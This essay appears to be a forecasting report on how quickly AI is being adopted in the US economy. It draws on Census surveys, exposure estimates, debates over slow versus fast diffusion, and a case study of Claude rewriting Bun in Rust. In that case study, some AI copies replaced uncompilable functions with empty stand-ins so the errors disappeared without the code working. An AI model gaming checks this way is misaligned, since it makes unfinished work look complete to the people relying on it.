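By late 2026 the strongest models could do work that very few people can. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote a program of about 535,000 lines in another programming language in 11 days. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

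Exposure estimates, which count the tasks that AI could do or speed up, cover more ordinary work. The best-known ones come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored the tasks that make up American occupations. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least double a worker's speed, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

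Estimates of this kind make poor forecasts. Anthropic cites an earlier, equally prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

In March 2026 Anthropic compared the 2023 scores with records of how people were using Claude. It counted a task as covered if a model could in theory speed it up and enough people were using Claude for it at work. It gave full weight to tasks that people handed over completely and half weight to tasks where Claude only helped.

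A hypothetical accounts clerk spends 50% of her time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score 0.5 and 20% on tasks that score 0. Her theoretical exposure is 65% (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). If people hand Claude the tasks that fill 10% of her time and use it as a helper on tasks that fill another 20%, her observed exposure is 20% (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5).

Computer and mathematical occupations had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero.

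The size of this gap is uncertain. The 2023 scores describe the models of that time, so they probably understate what AI can do now. The observed figures leave out use of ChatGPT, Gemini and other rivals to Claude. The half weight for assisted use also lowers them, so a job in which people used Claude as a helper on every task would score only 50%.

Feasibility was still a good guide to where people would use AI. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had rated about 97% of the tasks in Anthropic's records as feasible. But many feasible tasks hardly appeared in the records. For example, authorising drug refills got the highest feasibility score, and Anthropic found nobody using Claude for it. In most states the law still requires a doctor to sign.

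### How many firms use it

The most frequent count of firms using AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023. The Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. The first two figures in the table come from Esposito and Zhang, and the others come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Bureau's data.

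| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| two weeks to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| two weeks to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

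Reported use grew almost sevenfold in about three years between the first and last rows, but about a third of that rise came when the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It had first asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, to capture substantial uses, so a manufacturer whose office staff drafted emails with a chatbot could fairly answer no. Allen's figures imply that the new wording raised the share in manufacturing from about 5% to 12%, and in professional services from about 23% to 33%. Growth is easier to judge within each wording. The share grew 2.7-fold in two years under the narrow question and 1.4-fold in less than a year under the broad one.

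The second change came from an executive order of September 2026, which made the Bureau replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Willison, 2026). Since 19 October the Bureau has asked whether firms "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new question also gives different examples, such as generative SI for marketing and virtual SI agents for customer service.

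Some respondents may answer no because they don't think the new name fits their chatbot. The first results don't show this happening on a large scale, since the share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. In health care it fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had fallen just as far between two rounds in early 2026, when the wording didn't change.

Large firms use AI most. Willison calculates that an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used it over the six rounds to early October 2026, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. The share was between 21% and 24% among firms with fewer than 50 staff, and firms with one to four people were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen.

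Adoption varies much less with firm size than it would for custom-built systems, because even a two-person firm can set up a chatbot for almost nothing. As with cloud services, large firms also lead partly because a firm counts as a user if only one department uses AI.

Firms have predicted their own AI use well over short periods. In early 2025 about 9% expected to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the June figures were 20.6% and 21.7%.

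### Why another survey finds 78%

In November 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used AI, while another survey put the figure at 78%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.

Part of the difference comes from weighting. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny. Yotzov and colleagues weighted American firms by employment, so their 78% is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Firms with 250 or more staff make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

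Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to differences in who was sampled and how they were counted. Those differences can't explain all of it. Weighting the Census Bureau's October 2026 rates for each firm size by the employment shares in Allen's note gives about 34%. Even if every firm with 250 or more staff had used AI, the figure would be only about 68%.

Differences between the survey questions probably account for much of the remaining gap. The Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks. The executives saw a list that included text generation, visual content creation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticked any that their firm currently used. A list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget, and a firm counted as using AI if the executive ticked even one item. If only text tools are counted, the American figure falls from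 78% to 54%.

The surveys also differ in who answers them. About a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Chief executives and finance directors usually have a better view of the whole firm, but they may feel pressure to look modern, which would lead them to overstate its use of AI.

Neither survey captures staff who use AI without telling anyone, such as an analyst who pastes a report into her own chatbot account. Workplace surveys in 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of this. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives now report such high rates of use themselves. It could still matter in firms that say they don't use AI, but none of these surveys measures how much.

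The Census figure is the best available measure of the share of American firms using AI. The executives' figure is closer to an upper limit on how many people work somewhere that uses AI at all. A forecaster can use either, as long as she measures growth within a single series.

### How many people use it

Surveys of workers mostly fall between the two. About 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang. The figure is 55% in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), based on a survey that gave people a list of 11 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a February 2026 Gallup poll in which half of U.S. employees used AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly.

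Use outside work has grown just as fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, about one in seven people in the world and twelve times as many as in November 2023.

Esposito and Zhang compared AI with three earlier technologies by counting years from the first usable product of each. They chose the Niagara power line of 1896, the first mass-market personal computers of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995, and, for AI, GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019.

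| Technology | Clock starts | Use six to eight years later | Use came near or passed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896 | 10% of factory power | by 1919, year 23 |
| Personal computers | 1977 | 25% of workers | 1993, year 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% of workers | 2001, year 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% of workers | 2026, year 7 |

Measured this way, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. The pattern at home is similar. Between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI in years five and six. Household internet access reached that level in year five, computer ownership in year 22 and electric service in year 26.

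Any comparison of adoption speeds depends on the start date. Few people outside research used GPT-2, and if we count from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 instead, AI has been in use at work for only about three and a half years. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) apparently counts from about then, because it concludes that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that took the internet about five.

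The units also differ. The figures for computers, the internet and AI measure how many people use the technology at all, while the figure for motors is the share of all factory power that they supplied, which measures depth of use. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours in which people use it, which was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Shares of work hours and factory power aren't directly comparable, but by this rough comparison AI in its eighth year was no further along than electric motors were in theirs.

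### How deeply they use it

Most users spend little time with AI. Of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 28% did not use it in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. They averaged about 1.5 hours, or 4% of a 40-hour week. American employees averaged 1.8 hours.

According to the FRED Blog, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the average weekly user's share of working time with AI rose from about 15% to 16%. About three-quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from existing users using it more.

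Average use did rise among British executives, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week within a year. But much of the increase came from people starting to use AI, as the share who never used it fell from 45% to 25%.

Hours of use may become a worse measure as agents improve. If a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works through the night, only the ten minutes count. The tasks people delegate are a useful check. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI handled at least one task they used to give to a colleague or contractor. That is deeper use than asking for help with an email, but the 20% includes people who delegated only one such task.

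Some firms go much further in using AI. Appel and colleagues found that businesses and developers who connect Claude directly to their own software delegated the task to it in 77% of that use, compared with about half of conversations on its website. The cost of a task made little difference to how much these customers used Claude for it. Difficulty getting the right information to the model seemed to hold back more complex uses, and fixing this could require expensive work on a firm's data. The figures date from August 2025 and cover early adopters, who are likely to be deeper users than most.

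The Census Bureau's survey data on tasks show more clearly how rare such firms are. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises answers from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms using AI, 44% said it helped employees with work they already did, and 10% said it did a task that an employee used to do. Within that 10%, 7.1% said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier. About a fifth of firms use AI, so this is roughly one American firm in 700 (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.071).

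### What difference it has made

About nine in ten of the executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The average across all answers was a productivity gain of 0.29%. The smallest gain they could choose on the form was "up to 5%", so an executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have ticked "no impact", even if they had noticed the gain.

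Workers report larger gains, estimating that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged over users and non-users. The executives reported little of this gain, even allowing for the fact that they answered earlier. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did, or they may spend the saved time on things that don't raise sales.

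The J-curve offers a more hopeful explanation, in which firms are paying now for a reorganisation that will raise output later. It fits only a minority of firms using AI, because most haven't started to reorganise. In the Census Bureau's survey, 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Another 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

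The employment figures were just as flat. In the same survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their number of staff, while 2.3% said it had increased staff and 2.0% said it had reduced staff. The answers were almost identical two years earlier.

AI's effects do seem to appear where firms use it more deeply. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that American firms that used AI across more business functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and using AI for individual workers' tasks. These are correlations, and a firm that already planned to shrink may have turned to AI as part of the plan.

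Anthropic found something similar when it compared both kinds of exposure with official projections of job growth to 2034. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. Theoretical exposure, the estimate of what AI could do, had no relationship with the projections. The comparison doesn't test either measure against actual job growth.

Young workers may be an exception to the lack of effects. Anthropic estimated that after ChatGPT's launch, people aged 22 to 25 became 14% less likely to start a job in the occupations with the highest observed exposure, though the result was barely statistically significant. Unemployment in those occupations had not clearly risen.

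### Which reading of the slogan fits

"Whatever can be done digitally will be" could mean that each task will be done digitally somewhere, or that doing it digitally will become the norm. The first came true for AI almost immediately, since someone has by now used it for nearly every office task it can do. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) provides survey data to test the second. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI for some part of their job, and for more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it. If "norm" means that at least half of people use it, AI is already the norm in about 40% of occupations, but for less than 3% of tasks.

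Using the slogan to predict timing would have produced errors in both directions. A forecaster in 2019 who expected AI to reach American workers as slowly as the personal computer did would have predicted that about a quarter of them would use it by 2026, but nearly half did. A forecaster in 2023 who treated exposure as a prediction would have expected AI to cover 94% of computer and mathematical work within a few years. Three years later, Anthropic found that it covered a third, even though the models had improved far beyond the ones Eloundou and colleagues scored.

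## Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

AI reached American workers about as quickly as the internet did, but it assists only about 6% of their working hours. Some researchers expect that share to climb over decades, as the use of electric motors in factories did. Others, including the head of a leading AI company, expect the increase to take a few years. Developments in 2026 have somewhat weakened arguments on both sides.

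### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal". They use the word to mean that people, organisations and institutions will set the pace, so AI's economic effects will be large but take decades, even if the models improve very quickly.

They divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in his slides. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, firms, professions and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so even a sudden advance in methods would still have to be followed by three slower stages.

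On this view, products take a long time to develop because developers have to learn from failures in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but took more than two decades because safety limited how many cars could go on the road in each round. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra separates two delays in this argument: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to have products tested on them. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so many firms may have to go through the process separately.

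Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on regression, a decades-old statistical method. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals shows why caution can be reasonable. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it drew on diagnoses it was supposed to make.

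The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm has no reason to replace a simple formula if a complex model predicts only slightly better. Doctors' use of AI fits the thesis more directly. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Models have improved a great deal since 2024.

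The position has since shifted in emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they also think people can ease the bottlenecks. For example, if clinical trials become the obstacle after AI speeds up drug discovery, they want to know how to make the trials faster. This makes their thesis more useful to regulators but harder to turn into a predicted date, because the pace of deployment now depends on which reforms succeed.

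### Phones, cloud services and instant updates

The simplest argument that AI will spread faster is that it had a head start. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that the web quickly went from an obscure standard to a household name because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI had similar advantages when ChatGPT launched.

That explains the fast start, but the web had the same kind of advantage, and AI has reached workers at about the same speed. AI also needs computing power, which the head start doesn't fully cover. In his newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems could make computing power more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. Cheap uses of AI would probably survive such a rise, but long tasks for agents might not be worth the cost.

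Suppliers can also improve a model for all their users overnight, which no maker of electric motors could do. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion", where "deployment" means making a capability available. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users turned to them on any given day.

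The later release of OpenAI's GPT-5 supports the view that AI can spread faster. GPT-5 came with a switch that chose a thinking model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. An update can therefore spread almost instantly when it changes a default in a product people already use, but it can't change a bank's approval process in the same way.

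Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They noted that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, so growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. The slowdown did not last, and the number of users has since grown about sixfold. Their broader criticism, that the chart shows how many people use AI but not how much they use it, still holds.

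They conceded that instant availability had probably made diffusion "slightly faster". People who bought their first home computer in the 1990s had often had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, and they usually decide not to.

### Slow diffusion as an excuse

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the idea of a diffusion lag "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks the simpler explanation is that AI isn't capable enough. In February 2026 he put this argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

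Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Hiring a person is slow and risky, yet employers do it all the time and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI system should be much easier to take on. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, its copies could share what they know, and a firm that had vetted one copy could hire a thousand more. If such systems could do the work, firms would be rushing to use them. Since firms aren't, Patel concludes that the systems can't do it.

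He thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He has tried using language models for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and they do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job. He can coach a human editor for six months until she knows his taste and audience, but he can't do that with a model, so he still hires people.

The comparison with hiring leaves out the complementary investments that firms have already made for human workers, including contracts, managers, training, and rules about who answers for a mistake. These are in place on a new employee's first day, but firms often have to develop new ones for an AI system.

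Differences between firms are a better test, because firms that buy the same model at the same time get the same capability. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before a large food company does. The large firm has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks, and its leaders have to explain the plan to managers below them. The randomised trial in which start-ups found more uses for AI after studying other firms' examples also suggests that adoption depends on more than capability.

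Patel could still be right about many of the tasks that no firm has handed over to AI. His argument fits his own editing work well, since he is his own boss, likes the technology and has no compliance department. The gap between what models do in tests and what firms use them for therefore probably comes partly from limited capability and partly from slow diffusion. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

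Amodei's view falls between these two, and he expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology but "not infinitely fast". He thinks there is about an even chance that within one to three years there will be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of a system as capable as the best human experts. In his view, trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, or five at most.

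Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This growth was very fast, but it started from nothing, and one supplier can grow without AI spreading to new users, by winning customers from its rivals or selling more to a few heavy users. He expected the growth to slow in 2026.

He is confident about what the models will be able to do but unsure when customers will start paying for it, and his spending reflects this. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to order computing power before he knows the demand. Another two years of tenfold annual growth would bring revenue to about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If he bought computing power for that and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore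 planned for hundreds of billions.

### AI that does the integration work

People have usually needed years to fit a new technology to a firm. If AI can do that work itself, the slowest stages of adoption might speed up along with the others. Large software rewrites are a good test of this because engineers have long regarded them as slow, expensive and likely to fail.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes in unusual detail the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its 535,496 lines were in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it by hand, during which they could not fix bugs or add features, so he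 would never have done it that way.

He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections. After the code was reorganised, the compiler, which turns code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors. The copies fixed these, then fixed failing tests until all of them passed on the six types of machine that Bun supports. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

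Sumner still had to supervise. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's work. Later, some of them replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors without making the functions work. Both times he changed the instructions and carried on. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

Getting the program to users took longer than writing it. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, and Claude Code began running on it on 17 June. On 8 July, after 11 rounds of security review, other users could still get the new version only as a test release. The translation was about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand, but the work had already taken 66 days without a general release. If his estimate of a year included the same release work, the whole process was less than six times faster. Sumner, who made the estimate, works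 for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

Bun's rewrite weakens one part of the case for slow diffusion. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social media recommendation systems rely on general models but still need something like a million lines of hand-written code around them. Bun's rewrite added just over a million lines in 11 days. Systems like these still need the surrounding code, but people no longer have to write most of it.

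Cheaper engineering also changes which firms can afford AI. Assuming an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the Bun rewrite cost about a fifth of what three engineers would have. If the cost of the full ingredient-checking system for bakeries fell by the same proportion, the smallest bakery where it would pay for itself would have about 32 bakers instead of about 145. Many more firms could then justify the system, but the bakery with five bakers still could not.

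### How far software represents other work

Bun was a very favourable case. Its tests make more than a million checks, and they worked unchanged on the new version because they were written in a different language from the program itself. Willison calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite. The copies of Claude could use the tests to check their work without asking anyone. Sumner could undo mistakes, and he needed nobody's approval to merge the code.

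Some integration work in ordinary firms shares the first of these advantages. A firm replacing its billing system can run the old and new systems side by side for a month and compare every invoice. An AI system could use the differences as Claude used Bun's tests. But it could not use them to decide which of two conflicting customer records is right if the old system was also wrong, or whether the sales team should be allowed to see payment histories.

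Much professional work, such as preparing a court filing, has no such check, because experts reasonably disagree about the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automating this kind of work would change a profession far more than automating tasks that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their evaluations, leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected. Reviewers reject many human papers too, so whether newer models do better will be more informative than this first result. The group plans to repeat the test with those models.

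Amodei shares some of this doubt. He is very confident about tasks that can be verified, such as coding, and slightly less confident about tasks that are harder to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he says that skills learned on verifiable tasks already carry over substantially to others. Second Thoughts mentions the suggestion that a superhuman coder might develop general abilities, such as planning, that would help it improve quickly in other areas. If so, progress in software would later be repeated in other work.

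Patel also points out that a program's code records nearly everything a newcomer has to learn, and that few other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that a model can read the code and skip the months of learning, which is true only where the record exists. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to take over work sooner in occupations with complete written records and automatic checks, and should be wary of assuming that other occupations will change as fast as software.

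Even in software, writing code is only part of the job. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that he was too aggressive about coding progress, or at least about its diffusion. He also told Patel that coding models made the work only about 15 to 20% faster overall (13 to 17% less total time), up from perhaps 5% six months before. Amodei expects the gain to keep growing as AI takes over more of the remaining steps.

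### Systems that do a whole job

An AI system that can do an entire job might replace a worker without the firm having to reorganise, so the savings could arrive quite suddenly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a clerk takes five hours to handle an insurance claim, in ten steps of half an hour each. An AI system can do every other step, but each time the work passes between the system and the clerk, she spends 15 minutes explaining or checking. She still does five steps (2.5 hours) and handles nine handovers (2.25 hours), so the AI saves her only 15 minutes. If the system can do every step except the fifth, she needs just one hour, half of it for the two handovers. Raising the share of steps that AI can do from 50% to 90% therefore raises the time saved from 5% to 80%. If the system can do all ten steps, it saves her the full five hours.

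This is a good reason not to extrapolate linearly from today's slow growth in depth of use. A firm that sensibly ignored AI when it could do five of ten steps might adopt it within months once it can do nine.

Jobs often contain more steps than outsiders think. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on lorry drivers, who, besides driving, inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs, deal with paperwork and wait for a free loading bay. Highway driving is easier to automate than most of these tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to continue specifying what they want and overseeing the result, because a firm that hands over everything finds it harder to notice when something goes wrong. And even if a bank fully automated one clerk's job, each file would still have to wait for the next clerk.

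### Models that developers hold back

In nearly all the earlier cases, sellers wanted to sell as much as they could, and the delays came from customers, regulators or missing partners. In 2026, however, an AI developer delayed one of its own products on safety grounds. The closest earlier parallel is Waymo's pause on freeways.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better than earlier models at hacking into computer systems. These organisations were to use it to secure their software before others had anything similar. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed general access to this class of model by about two months.

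The Bun rewrite took place during that gap. Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable 5 in May, so an outside firm could not have matched the result with the same model at the time. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that after the launch, Fable was unavailable for a while because the US government had imposed export controls.

Later delays could be longer. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies, some of them senior, asked the US government in a statement to help pace AI progress. If the government agreed, customers might wait much longer than two months for new models.

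A delay in releasing a stronger model would change little for most firms at first. They use only a small part of what the public models can do, and are limited mainly by their own data, rules and habits. Programmers and security teams would notice much sooner because they already use the strongest models available. A rival can end the delay by releasing a comparable model, unless governments or the companies agree on a common pace.

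Feasibility would be a worse guide to deployment if AI companies kept their strongest models to themselves, because no one else could buy them. The companies' own researchers would still use these models, so AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy went without them.

### Observations that would favour each side

A new model is poor evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. When GPT-5 disappointed many people, some became more sympathetic to the view, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. Their thesis is that change will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so only evidence about how AI is used can count against it. However, they say the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

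The share of work hours with AI assistance is the best single series to watch. It grew by about 28% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, and at that rate it would reach about 10% by mid-2028. Reaching 20% by then would require growth of nearly 80% a year and would strongly favour the view that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies, while a share below 10% would favour the slower view. The number of tasks that workers delegate completely is a useful second series.

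Slow growth in hours could result from either missing capability or slow diffusion, so Patel's argument needs a different test. Researchers could look for tasks on which an AI system, using a firm's real records, matches the firm's own staff when reviewers don't know who did the work. If firms routinely use such systems within months, Patel is right that capability was the obstacle, but if the systems are still unused two years later, he is wrong, at least for those tasks. The clearest case would be a model that learned on the job as well as a new employee, since Patel thinks AI lacks that ability.

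The slower view implies that firms will use AI deeply only after changing how they work, while the whole-job argument implies that some will do so with hardly any changes. Researchers could look for evidence on this by comparing firms' answers to the US Census Bureau, which already asks how they use AI and what they changed to use it.

If the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its general sale grows from a few months to a year or more, new capabilities will reach users later even if customers are ready for them.

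## Forecasting when an AI capability will be deployed

A deployment forecast should give a range of dates for a stated level of use, so that people can plan around it and later check it. Forecasters can produce one in six steps, illustrated below with AI that renews routine prescriptions without a doctor's signature, which Utah already allows on a trial basis. The durations in the example are invented.

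1. Name the capability and the unit of use. "AI in pharmacies" could mean the share of pharmacies that have the software or the share of renewals it handles alone, and one figure may be ten times the other. The unit here is the share of routine renewals that no doctor signs.
2. Estimate the share worth doing, which sets the ceiling. Leave out pharmacies too small to cover the set-up cost, and drugs for which an error would cost more than the system saves.
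3. List the constraints and give each a shortest and a longest duration. Separate those that hold everyone back, such as a law, from those that each user clears alone, such as staff training.
4. Decide which constraints people can work on at the same time and which have to wait for another.
5. Take a speed of adoption from past cases that resemble this one in who pays, how many parties have to invest and what an error costs.
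6. Write down in advance which observations would change the estimate, with numbers where possible.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a state needs one to four years to change its law, insurers need one to two years to offer cover, and software firms need one to two years to connect the system to pharmacy records. If all three start now, deployment waits only for the slowest. But insurers may refuse to price the risk until the law settles who is liable, and then the legal and insurance delays add up.

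| | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three work at the same time | 1 year | 4 years |
| Insurers wait for the law, software firms don't | 2 years | 6 years |
| Each waits for the one before | 3 years | 8 years |

If AI agents cut the software work to a month, the wait in the last row would fall by one to two years. The other two rows would not change, because faster engineering speeds up deployment only when engineering is what delays it.

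Combining the ranges also requires allowing for the chance that any one constraint takes longer than usual. If each of three independent constraints has an even chance of clearing within two years, the chance that all three do is 12.5% (0.5³). A forecast based on the typical date for the slowest one will therefore usually be too early. Adding up the longest durations will usually give a date that is too late, because independent delays rarely all run to their maximum. Delays that share a cause, such as one understaffed state health department, may all do so.

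Once the wait is over, the number of years adoption takes to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half, on a logistic curve, is about 2.2 divided by the speed. EU firms' use of paid cloud services grew at a speed of about 0.15 a year from 2014 to 2025, assuming a ceiling of 100%, so that rise would take nearly 15 years. American firms' use of AI to produce goods or services grew at about 0.51 a year between September 2023 and October 2025, so the same rise would take just over four years.

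In the middle row of the table, use would therefore reach half its ceiling in roughly 6 to 21 years, not counting the time to reach the first tenth. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the speed, so a better comparison would narrow it more than a better guess about the law would. Medicare's telehealth visits, for example, jumped as soon as the payment rule changed, because patients already had phones.

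Past deployment speeds already include the time firms spent on training, data and reorganisation. A forecaster who adds those delays again counts them twice, so only constraints that hold everyone back should affect the starting date.

### Hinton's forecast for radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine-learning conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

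Hinton made a forecast about capability and gave advice about jobs. The forecast was partly right. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, and about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer.

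The number of approved products did multiply. Lee and Youn (2026) found in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 15 AI devices for radiology up to 2015, 347 from 2020 to 2022 and 614 from 2023 to 2025.

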